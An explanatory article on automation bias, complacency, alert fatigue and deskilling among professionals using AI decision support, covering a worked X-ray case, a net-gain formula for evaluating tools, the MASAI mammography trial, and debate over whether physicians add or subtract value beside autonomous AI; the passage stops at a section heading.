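# Keeping professionals able to notice harm when they work with AI tools

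## How a tool changes what a professional notices

Decision support is software that gives a professional a recommendation, score, alert or draft but leaves the formal decision to them. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has outlined a possible tumour, a benefits official opens a claim with a fraud score, or an engineer reviews code that a language model wrote. These tools often help. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, reported that most research on clinical decision support shows better performance overall. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 controlled trials in which computerised support improved both the process of care and patient outcomes. But Goddard and colleagues also warned that the tools bring new errors, which people often fail to recognise.

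Many of those errors are failures to notice harm. Noticing harm means seeing that a case involves a present or likely injury to someone, whether or not the tool flags it. Professionals who used to form their view of a case from the raw material now often start from the software's output. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes clinicians as moving from making decisions to reviewing what AI has produced. This assumes that people review consistently, which AHRQ points out they do not always do.

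An AI tool's output comes in four forms, each requiring different work from the reviewer. A recommendation is a proposed answer, such as a diagnosis or a shortlist of applicants. An alert signals that something may be wrong, and people easily read its absence as a sign that nothing is. A score is a number or a risk band, and the reviewer has to work out what to do about it, often without knowing what produced it. A draft is finished-looking work, such as a visit note, a letter, or a block of code, that the reviewer edits and signs. A draft doesn't show what it leaves out, so the reviewer has to fill any gaps from memory or the source material. One product can combine several forms. For example, a sepsis tool may compute a score all day and send an alert when the score crosses a threshold.

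### One X-ray in four steps

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman of 80 comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A radiologist opens her chest X-ray, on which software has correctly marked a patch in the right lung as probable pneumonia. The image also shows several healing rib fractures of different ages, which the referral does not mention. She may be falling at home, she may have a bone disease, or somebody may be hurting her.

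The radiologist first has to give the case time and look at all of it. Software that sorts the worklist can bring this image forward by hours, but it also puts the images it rates as normal at the back, where a radiologist at the end of a shift may give each a few seconds.

A tired clinician reading a chest image may miss a rib fracture, and a tool that detects fractures could help her notice it. A tool trained only on lung disease would mark the lung but not the ribs, and the lung finding could seem to explain the patient's cough completely. AHRQ uses the term "functional fixedness" for the risk that clinicians may be less likely to consider other diagnoses once a model has supplied a plausible one.

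Judging what the sign means requires facts from outside the image. Software can help by retrieving her earlier X-rays, which would date the fractures. It does less well with facts that nobody has entered, and a decision that is valid given everything in the record can still be a bad one. Janhonen and colleagues give the example of a discharge algorithm that sends home for physiotherapy a patient who can barely walk and lives up several flights of stairs.

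Finally, she has to act or speak up. She may need to telephone the ward, put the fractures in the report, and perhaps ask for a safeguarding referral. A reporting tool can make this easier by providing a ready-made referral form. It can also make this harder if the drafted report has no place for an unexplained injury, or if accepting the draft takes one click but an override (a decision that departs from the tool's output) requires a written justification.

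Fixing one step may not fix another. A better fracture detector doesn't help a patient whose radiologist saw the fractures but didn't call anyone. Many experiments on decision support record only the person's final response, so it can be hard to tell which step failed.

### The names of the errors

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than the evidence warrants, as when a recruiter invites the top five applicants in a software ranking without opening their files. In an experiment on preselecting job applicants, *Check the box!* confirmed that how intensively people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions.

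Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. The nursing paper *Deciding with the machine* sketches a typical scene in which a novice delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because "the system did not flag anything". A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice when evidence against it is available, as when a doctor withholds a suitable drug because of a mistaken interaction alert. Participants in the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made both kinds of mistake, overlooking prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acting on clinically wrong alerts. When the alerts were right, prescribing errors fell sharply.

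Complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. An engineer who has found nothing wrong in forty generated changes and reads only the test results for the forty-first has become complacent. Automation bias is giving the system's output too much weight, which can happen even when a person checks thoroughly. For example, a reviewer may open every file and still defer to the tool's ranking over their own judgment.

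Alert fatigue sets in when people have seen many false or unimportant warnings and begin to respond less to new ones. *Deciding with the machine* describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false sepsis alerts, gets her third of the night for a patient she finds stable and dismisses it by reflex. The same ward can also suffer from the opposite problem, complacency, in which staff rely too much on the alarms. More sensitive alarms may catch what a complacent nurse would miss, but they also give her more alerts to dismiss.

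Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after working with a tool that does part of it. AHRQ's example is a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency, or confidence, in reading studies without an algorithm. AHRQ also raises the possibility that tools that write drafts weaken memory. People remember what they have written better than what they have only read, so a doctor whose notes come from an automatic scribe may recall less about the patient at the next visit.

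### From control rooms to cockpits

Most of these ideas are older than the current tools. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. That usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, both of which are harder than they look.

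She cited vigilance experiments suggesting that even a motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log did not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs more skill than usual because the process is behaving abnormally. It also requires an up-to-date understanding of the plant's state. Operators who ran a process by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to develop that understanding, but someone who has just responded to an alarm does not have it.

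Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, the person who must approve its decisions has no better standard to check them against. She called checking them "an impossible task" and thought the operator could at most judge whether the decisions looked acceptable. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

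The paper is an argument supported by few measurements, and not all of it applies to a hospital or a benefits office. The half-hour limit probably applies less directly to a radiologist, who handles one case after another instead of watching an unchanging dial, but she still faces the full problem of checking a system that performs better than she does on average.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this question in the laboratory in the 1990s. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", and reports tests with professional pilots in simulated flights. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots used displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the experimenters reminded them during preparation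 that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the crew alerting system then falsely reported a fire, virtually all of them shut down an engine. Mosier and colleagues also found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the joint work, includes the comparison with unaided people that a cockpit trial of this kind lacks. Eighty students each completed eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

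| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right: correct responses | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce: missed | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 on which the aid's instruction was wrong: instruction followed | 3.9 | does not apply |
| All 100: correct responses | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall, by five events in a hundred. But they missed about 40% of the events that the aid did not announce, compared with 3% for the unaided students. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the aid had no drawback. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the missed events are, and it plainly is worthwhile if they are map markers.

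The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 81 or 82% on average when it was right 94% of the time. They still followed its wrong instructions in roughly two cases out of three. Warning staff that the software makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to deal with automation bias, since these participants had heard the warning and, judging by their estimates, believed it. They were students doing a dull task for course credit, so the pilots' behaviour is better evidence that expertise does not remove the problem.

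### Attention, and the cost of checking

In an influential 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered an explanation for why people follow tools they doubt. They treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people distribute attention. A person with several things to do pays less attention to whatever seems to be running well on its own. With a reliable system this almost never causes a problem, so the habit grows. They also described how some people look at a gauge that contradicts the aid and do not take it in. They found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice or instruction does not remove them. Janhonen and colleagues, who draw on the same line of work, describe complacency as partly "learned carelessness" from which experts have no special protection.

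On this account, the danger is greatest where people juggle tasks, as pilots do, but *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed the experiments and found automation bias in single tasks too. It typically appeared there when people were diagnosing something rather than monitoring it, and when the output was hard to check. Comparing an aid's message with a gauge takes a glance, while checking a drug alert can mean opening a reference work, looking up the patient's kidney function and weighing one risk against another. At some point it becomes easier to believe the alert. Someone choosing a tool could therefore ask the vendor how long a competent person needs to establish that a given output is wrong.

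The explanation based on mental effort is less certain than the observation itself. Lyell and Coiera noted that few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. In the electronic prescribing experiment, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected these errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that people who made omission errors had a lower cognitive load than others, whereas the theory of overload would predict a higher one. Perhaps their load was lower because they were not checking. The results do support the link in the paper's title, since people who checked less made more errors when the software was wrong.

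### What is known about current AI

The best-known figures from medicine come from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, the researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 of the 40 test cases carried a wrong one. The study measures how far people will follow advice labelled as AI, and its percentages do not predict results with any particular product.

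In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that evidence for it in work with generative AI has accumulated since the report of January 2025. They highlight a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they held more favourable attitudes to AI. The effect of extra effort fits well with what Lyell and Coiera found about the effort of checking. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong.

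Bengio and colleagues caution that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability, so no single figure describes it. Many of the proposed remedies come from work on older kinds of automation. Long-term evidence is scarce, and it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. A common worry is that fluent, assured prose makes people trust a language model more than they would a bare score. *Augmentation or erosion* calls this plausible but reports finding no study that had tested it directly.

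### Seeing that someone is at stake

In every experiment described so far, noticing meant detecting a fact. The woman with the rib fractures needs more from her radiologist, who could see the fractures, write "old rib fractures" and move on. A radiologist who did that would lack what the American psychologist James Rest called moral sensitivity, which is the recognition that a situation affects somebody's welfare, together with some idea of how one's own possible actions would affect that person. In the model of moral behaviour that Rest developed in the 1980s, moral sensitivity comes before moral judgement, motivation and character. People who lack it in a given case never start reasoning about the moral question.

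A tool can change what a professional notices separately from its effect on detection. Software that labels a benefits claim "high risk" directs the official's attention towards possible fraud, and the official may then see the claimant's illness as an inconsistency in the file. A differently designed screen might show the illness first.

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that moral skill depends on practice. People learn to see what a situation demands by responding to many such situations and finding out how each one went. If machines take over the occasions for practice, she reasoned, newcomers may not develop the skill and it may weaken in others. Bainbridge had said much the same about process operators, whose working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Vallor also thought technology could instead give people more or better practice. Janhonen and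 colleagues express a similar hope when they suggest that time saved by automation could go to patients. Which outcome occurs depends a good deal on what the tool takes over. An AI scribe may increase the practice that matters if it frees a doctor to look at the patient, but probably not if it lets the clinic book more patients per hour.

Little of this has been measured, although psychologists can measure moral sensitivity. Rest worked with Muriel Bebeau on a test in which dental students respond to recorded scenes from practice, and raters score which ethical issues they notice. The experiments on automation counted missed gauges, wrong prescriptions and misread mammograms, but did not test whether participants still recognised a person in danger when the tool could not detect the danger. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians detected fewer tumours unaided after some months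 of AI-assisted work, but that is a loss of perceptual skill. The extension to moral skill is Vallor's argument by analogy, which seems reasonable but is untested in the studies described here.

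## Working out whether person and tool together catch more harm

Someone deciding whether to introduce a tool needs to know how much harm staff catch with it, compared with how much they catch now. Vendors can usually state a different figure, which is how often the tool is right on a set of test cases. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* makes a similar point about medical research, where many studies still compare an AI system with physicians, although in practice the physicians would be using it. A hospital or benefits office can do much of the measurement on its own past cases before signing a contract.

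### Harms, cases and a baseline

The first step is to list the harms that matter. The people who handle the cases should write the list, using complaints and incident reports, because a list copied from the product's specification will include only what the product is designed to detect. For chest X-rays, the list might include pneumonia and lung tumours, but also misplaced feeding tubes and unexplained rib fractures.

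Staff then review past cases with known outcomes, without the tool. This measures their unaided performance, which is needed to tell later whether the tool helped. The measurement takes two numbers for each harm: sensitivity, the share of real harms that staff flag, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that they leave unflagged. Both are needed because a child-protection team could reach 100% sensitivity by reporting every family, or 100% specificity by reporting none.

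Next, staff work through comparable cases with the tool, and an analyst separates the cases the tool got right from those it got wrong. The analyst has to judge the tool separately for each harm. If the software correctly marks a pneumonia but misses broken ribs, it counts as right for pneumonia and wrong for fractures. A vendor's accuracy figure covers only the harms the vendor tested.

### The net gain

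The results then go into a short formula:

net gain = q × (gain when the tool is right) − (1 − q) × (loss when it is wrong)

Here q is the share of cases the tool gets right. The gain when it is right and the loss when it is wrong are changes from unaided performance, in percentage points. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians' accuracy fell from 62% to 50% when the AI was wrong, so 12 points is a plausible loss. This example assumes a gain of 4 points. The tool breaks even when q equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and loss, which is 12/16, or 75%. At q = 90%, the net gain is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 12 = 2.4 points.

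This treats every error as equally bad. If errors on cases the tool gets wrong count five times as much, the second term at q = 90% becomes 6.0 and the result is a loss of 2.4 points.

| Share of cases the tool gets right | Net gain if all errors count equally | Net gain if errors on the tool's wrong cases count five times |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2.4 | −21.6 |
| 75% | 0 | −12.0 |
| 90% | +2.4 | −2.4 |
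| 95% | +3.2 | +0.8 |
| 98% | +3.7 | +2.7 |

The heavier weight raises break-even from 75% to about 94%. Choosing the weight requires a judgement about harm that can't be derived from statistics. A fivefold weight might suit a tool that fails mostly on unusual presentations, where a missed diagnosis can be fatal, and whose successes save a repeat appointment. It seems wise to set the weight before seeing the results, because afterwards it is easy to choose one that favours the tool.

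Skitka's student experiment, described above, provides all the numbers for the formula. The aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and on those, students with the aid scored 12.6 percentage points higher than students without it. On the other 12, they scored about 51 points lower. The net gain is 0.88 × 12.6 − 0.12 × 51, or about 5 points, which matches the difference in total scores. If a mistake on one of those 12 events mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on one of the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good.

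The gain and the loss need measuring again after a substantial upgrade to the tool. The formula is easy to misuse here, because complacency may make the loss grow as q rises, and changing q alone would then overstate the benefit. Suppose an upgrade takes q from 90% to 95%, and the staff relax enough for the loss to go from 12 points to 40. The net gain then falls from 2.4 points to 1.8, although the tool makes half as many errors. These figures are invented, but a loss of 40 seems plausible given Skitka's 51 points.

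A test may also contain too few of the tool's mistakes to measure the loss precisely. A tool that is right 90% of the time gets only 20 cases wrong in a test of 200. If one person reads each of those 20 and is right about half the time, the standard error on that rate is about 11 percentage points, nearly as large as the loss in the example. Adding extra wrong cases to the test, while still using the real q in the formula, would reduce this error. However, people who see a mistake in every third case soon learn to distrust the tool, so the test may then understate the loss in ordinary work, where mistakes are rare. Spreading the extra cases over several weeks would help somewhat.

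### A trial with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested how wrong advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and planted errors in three of the six for the other half.

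Three physicians then scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

The 14-point loss probably understates how much a wrong recommendation hurts the performance of someone who reads it. Three of the flawed group's six cases came with sound advice, so if performance on those did not change, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. On the other hand, 44 physicians is a small sample, and a usable product would make far fewer than three errors in six cases.

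Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have worsened the doctors' diagnoses. A mistaken referral letter would do the same without any automation. The objection has merit because both groups in the trial had AI advice. The trial shows that wrong AI advice leads to worse diagnoses than correct AI advice, which would be true of advice from almost anyone.

A copy of the trial's registry entry at Veeva counts against the objection. It describes the planted errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify, whereas even a careful reader could not catch a falsified laboratory result. But the researchers only expected that doctors could identify the errors, and they had no group without advice to confirm this.

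A third group of physicians could get the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe that a colleague had written them. If their scores fell just as far, the cause would be wrong advice in general. If they fell less, the rest of the loss would be due to the advice coming from an AI.

A fourth group, given no advice, would be more useful to someone choosing a tool. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the 14 points comes from the gain from right advice and how much from the loss from wrong advice, and the formula uses each separately. If unaided physicians had scored 80%, the sound set would have raised their score by about 5 points and the flawed set would have lowered it by about 7. If they had scored 75%, the flawed set would have lowered their score very little.

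Even if wrong information from any source would cause the same errors, the patient is no better off, so this objection does little to defend a tool that fails the test, though it does affect the choice of remedy. If a colleague's mistaken note would have misled these physicians just as badly, teaching them more about the weaknesses of AI probably won't help much, and the money would be better spent on keeping wrong output off the screen or making it quicker to check.

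### When the pair beats both of its members

The formula compares people who have the tool with people who do not. For some tasks an organisation could also let the tool decide alone, and comparing against that option often gives a different result.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The differences are given in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results on different scales can be averaged. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

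Which of the two was better mattered a great deal. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used one design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both of these:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
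|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the tool, which fits the two tasks. This skill would matter in nearly all of the systems, since more than 95% left the final decision to a person. The example also shows that a break-even figure applies only to the task and people it was calculated from. Although 73% is just under the 75% calculated above, both groups still gained from having the AI, by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds.

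The 2024 analysis covers mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies, covering 1,955 results from 420 papers. As in 2024, people with AI did better than people alone, this time by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35. Gains over unaided people were again larger where the AI alone did better than the person alone. They were also larger where the person and the AI took different parts of the task, and where the AI explained its output, although explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

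AI agents found, screened and read the papers for the update, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. They call their findings about explanations and divided work exploratory. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one product. An organisation that could let the tool work alone should therefore run its own test of how well the tool does alone.

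However, a small test may not settle the comparison. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared aided physicians with the AI alone and estimated that the physicians' odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's. The 95% interval ran from 0.45 to 3.44, so either could have been much better.

People can also waste a good tool by ignoring it. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard, in which an AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. In the formula, this reduced the gain when the tool is right. Staff who never follow the tool get a net gain of zero however good it is, and a buyer who checked only for automation bias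 would miss the reason.

### The case for leaving the physician out

A professional who checks an AI system may add harm if the system does better alone. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) made that case about doctors. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel wrote the essay with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some, perhaps many, clinical workflows by 2030. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) discloses that Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

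They argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. In one of the studies they cite, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists who reviewed 302 of them. From this they claim that physicians who correct such a system will tend to make its results worse. They base this claim on the 2024 meta-analysis and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. They explain it by saying that experts tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and that experts' own skills may fade as they rely on it.

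The meta-analysis supports the claim, although Medical Economics reports that 20 or more of its 106 experiments were medical. The clinical review is weaker support because it found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone, not that they did worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises what appears to be the same review as showing that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both clinician and AI less often than expected. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, puts the improvement over clinicians alone at seven percentage points.

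The American Medical Association, which has an obvious interest in the answer, rejected the conclusion. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the association's chief executive, John Whyte, asking whether performing a diagnostic test is really the practice of medicine. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, Whyte also objected that many of the studies were unblinded simulations and that some contradict the thesis. The essay concedes that most of the evidence comes from simulated consultations, and that in a few recent studies physicians alone equalled or beat the AI, including on cases with atypical features.

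Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, granted that AI will often outperform doctors when somebody has already put the facts in order, and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. But he argued that patients usually don't know which facts matter, citing an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when laypeople described the case than when it received a written clinical summary. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They wrote that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and that one had turned the worst headache of a patient's life into a "bad headache". They preferred a study of 461 real visits in which an AI questioned patients directly. The AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who had access to the AI's recommendations.

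Those 461 visits are the best evidence for their side because the patients were real. But it is unclear how many of the physicians read the AI's recommendations, and about 30% of the participants in Qazi and colleagues' trial never consulted theirs. The comparison was also of recommendations rather than patient outcomes. Ranji's main concern in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* is that better scores on steps such as diagnosing or following guidelines need not mean better care. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed.

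Wachter also observed that automatic doors should have made doormen redundant, but doormen do a good deal besides opening doors. Emanuel and Baker-Butler replied that keeping a doorman does not cause deaths, whereas keeping a physician may. Both points are fair, and an organisation can weigh them by going back to its list of harms. Suppose that among 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 show pneumonia and 10 show injuries from violence. The software alone finds 90 of the pneumonias and none of the injuries. A radiologist working with the software dismisses a few correct findings and gets 86 pneumonias, but she also sees 6 of the injuries. Someone who studied only pneumonia would recommend removing her, although with her the hospital catches 92 harms instead of 90, and the six injuries may well be the more serious ones.

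The balance would shift if the next version of the software also checked for injuries. Vinay Prasad, another physician who replied to the essay, thought it entirely possible that AI alone will eventually make some decisions better than a doctor with AI. It seems reasonable to count a human check as a safeguard only after somebody has tested it, including on harms the software was not built to find.

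### Why agreement with the tool is a poor measure

How often staff accept a tool's output is an especially poor measure of whether they catch its mistakes. Suppose a tool is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two officials each accept 90 of its answers. One rejects the ten wrong answers and gets every case right, while the other rejects ten right answers, accepts all the wrong ones and gets 80 cases right. Many organisations will be tempted to measure acceptance, or how much staff say they trust the tool, because both are easier to measure than how much harm staff and tool catch together.

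*Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticises studies of clinical decision support more broadly. Researchers usually measure trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which the paper shortens to "TRAP". All four measures assume that the clinician accepts or rejects an answer to the same question that the AI was trained on. Clinicians often do something in between, such as following part of a recommendation because the case is urgent. The tool may also play a different role on the ward than in the study. For example, a suggestion that seemed valuable in a test is unnecessary if it appears after the doctor has entered the order.

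The AI's task is usually only part of what the clinician is trying to do. A wrong diagnosis from the tool may still lead a doctor to run a test or book an early follow-up that helps the patient, but a study that scores only the diagnosis will count this as harm. A tool can also help outside the decision itself, such as when clinicians use its explanation to discuss a choice with a patient or justify it to a colleague.

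This also applies to the net-gain formula, which sorts every output into right or wrong. The formula can overstate the loss if wrong outputs prompt useful checks, and overstate the gain if right ones arrive too late to matter. *Over-Relying on Reliance* is a position paper with no new experiment, so it does not show how large these distortions are. It supports keeping measures of trust and reliance where they suit the task, but recommends running the test within clinicians' ordinary work and measuring what they are trying to achieve. For a radiologist, it suggests asking for the diagnosis as free text, as she would write it for a real patient, instead of offering her the AI's answer to accept.

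A hospital that tested its X-ray software in this way could include the film of the 80-year-old woman with the rib fractures. The radiologist would write a normal report, and the hospital would then check whether the report mentioned the fractures and called them unexplained, and whether the radiologist telephoned the ward. After adopting the software, the hospital could keep checking with seeded cases, which are test cases with known answers placed in ordinary work.

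## Deciding when in the work the tool speaks

A hospital that has tested its X-ray software and decided to keep it still has to choose when the radiologist sees the output. The timing may not change the software's accuracy, but it affects how much of each film she examines without the software's influence.

### Four arrangements for one X-ray

In the earlier case of the 80-year-old woman whose film shows pneumonia and unexplained rib fractures, sorting software would process the film before anyone opened it. The result would set her place in the queue or the number of people who read the film. If her lungs were clear, a radiologist would still examine the film but would have little reason to expect a finding, which makes omission errors more likely. If nobody reads the low-ranked films, nobody will catch any harm the software misses in them.

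When the software gives its opinion first, the radiologist opens the film and sees the patch in the lung already outlined. She can look at the whole film, but she starts from the outline. She is more likely to make a commission error if the outline is wrong, and an omission error if the injury lies outside it, as the fractures do.

The hospital could instead hide the outline until she has recorded her own findings. She then has to search the whole film unaided, and the software may still catch something she missed. But she may drop a correct finding because the software did not mark it, or defend a wrong one because she has already committed to it. She may also rush her first look if she knows that help is coming.

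Finally, she and the software can each record an opinion, and then she or a group of colleagues reviews the differences. She examines the whole film once and the disputed points twice. The weakness is that the review covers only disagreements, so if both opinions miss a problem in the ribs, nobody will discuss it.

Software can also run in the background and send an alert only when it finds a problem, which adds the difficulty of false alarms.

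### Sorting 100,000 mammograms

The best evidence for sorting comes from breast screening. Most organised programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*, a case usually goes to a consensus meeting or arbitration if both readers find it suspicious or they disagree. This process improves accuracy but takes a lot of radiologists' time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of the German programme, describes the work as repetitive, with hundreds of images a week, most showing no sign of cancer.

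The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used commercial software to decide how many radiologists would read each examination. The software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the readers. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

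Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. They randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. Their main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. Some of these tumours will have grown only after the screening, but interval cancers are still a good measure of missed harm because they do not depend on anyone's second opinion of the image.

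| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Larger interval cancers (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, and nearly all of the reduction came from the sorting. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share of examinations that went to a single reader at about 90%. That averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer.

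### What the trial established

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was less than 1.20 times the rate without it. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met this criterion because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

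Choosing the margin means judging how much harm is acceptable. Twenty per cent of 1.76 is about 0.35, so the trial could have passed without ruling out about 30 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. A programme that considers this too many would need a narrower margin and a larger trial.

Passing does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although AusDoc's headline says it does. The result is compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with an uncertainty range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

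The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the AI group's figure is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Many of the remaining 1.2 would presumably have been found at the next screening round. Others might never have made the woman ill, in which case she would have been treated unnecessarily.

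*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Gommers and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread from where they began and are the usual concern about overtreatment. Both findings favour the panel's view, but two years of follow-up cannot settle it.

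Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, listed other limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection was also higher with AI in two other countries. It was 6.7 per 1,000 instead of 5.7 in the German study of 463,094 women, and it rose from 7.0 to 8.2 in the Danish programme while false positives fell. Neither study randomised the women.

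### Where the readers were looking

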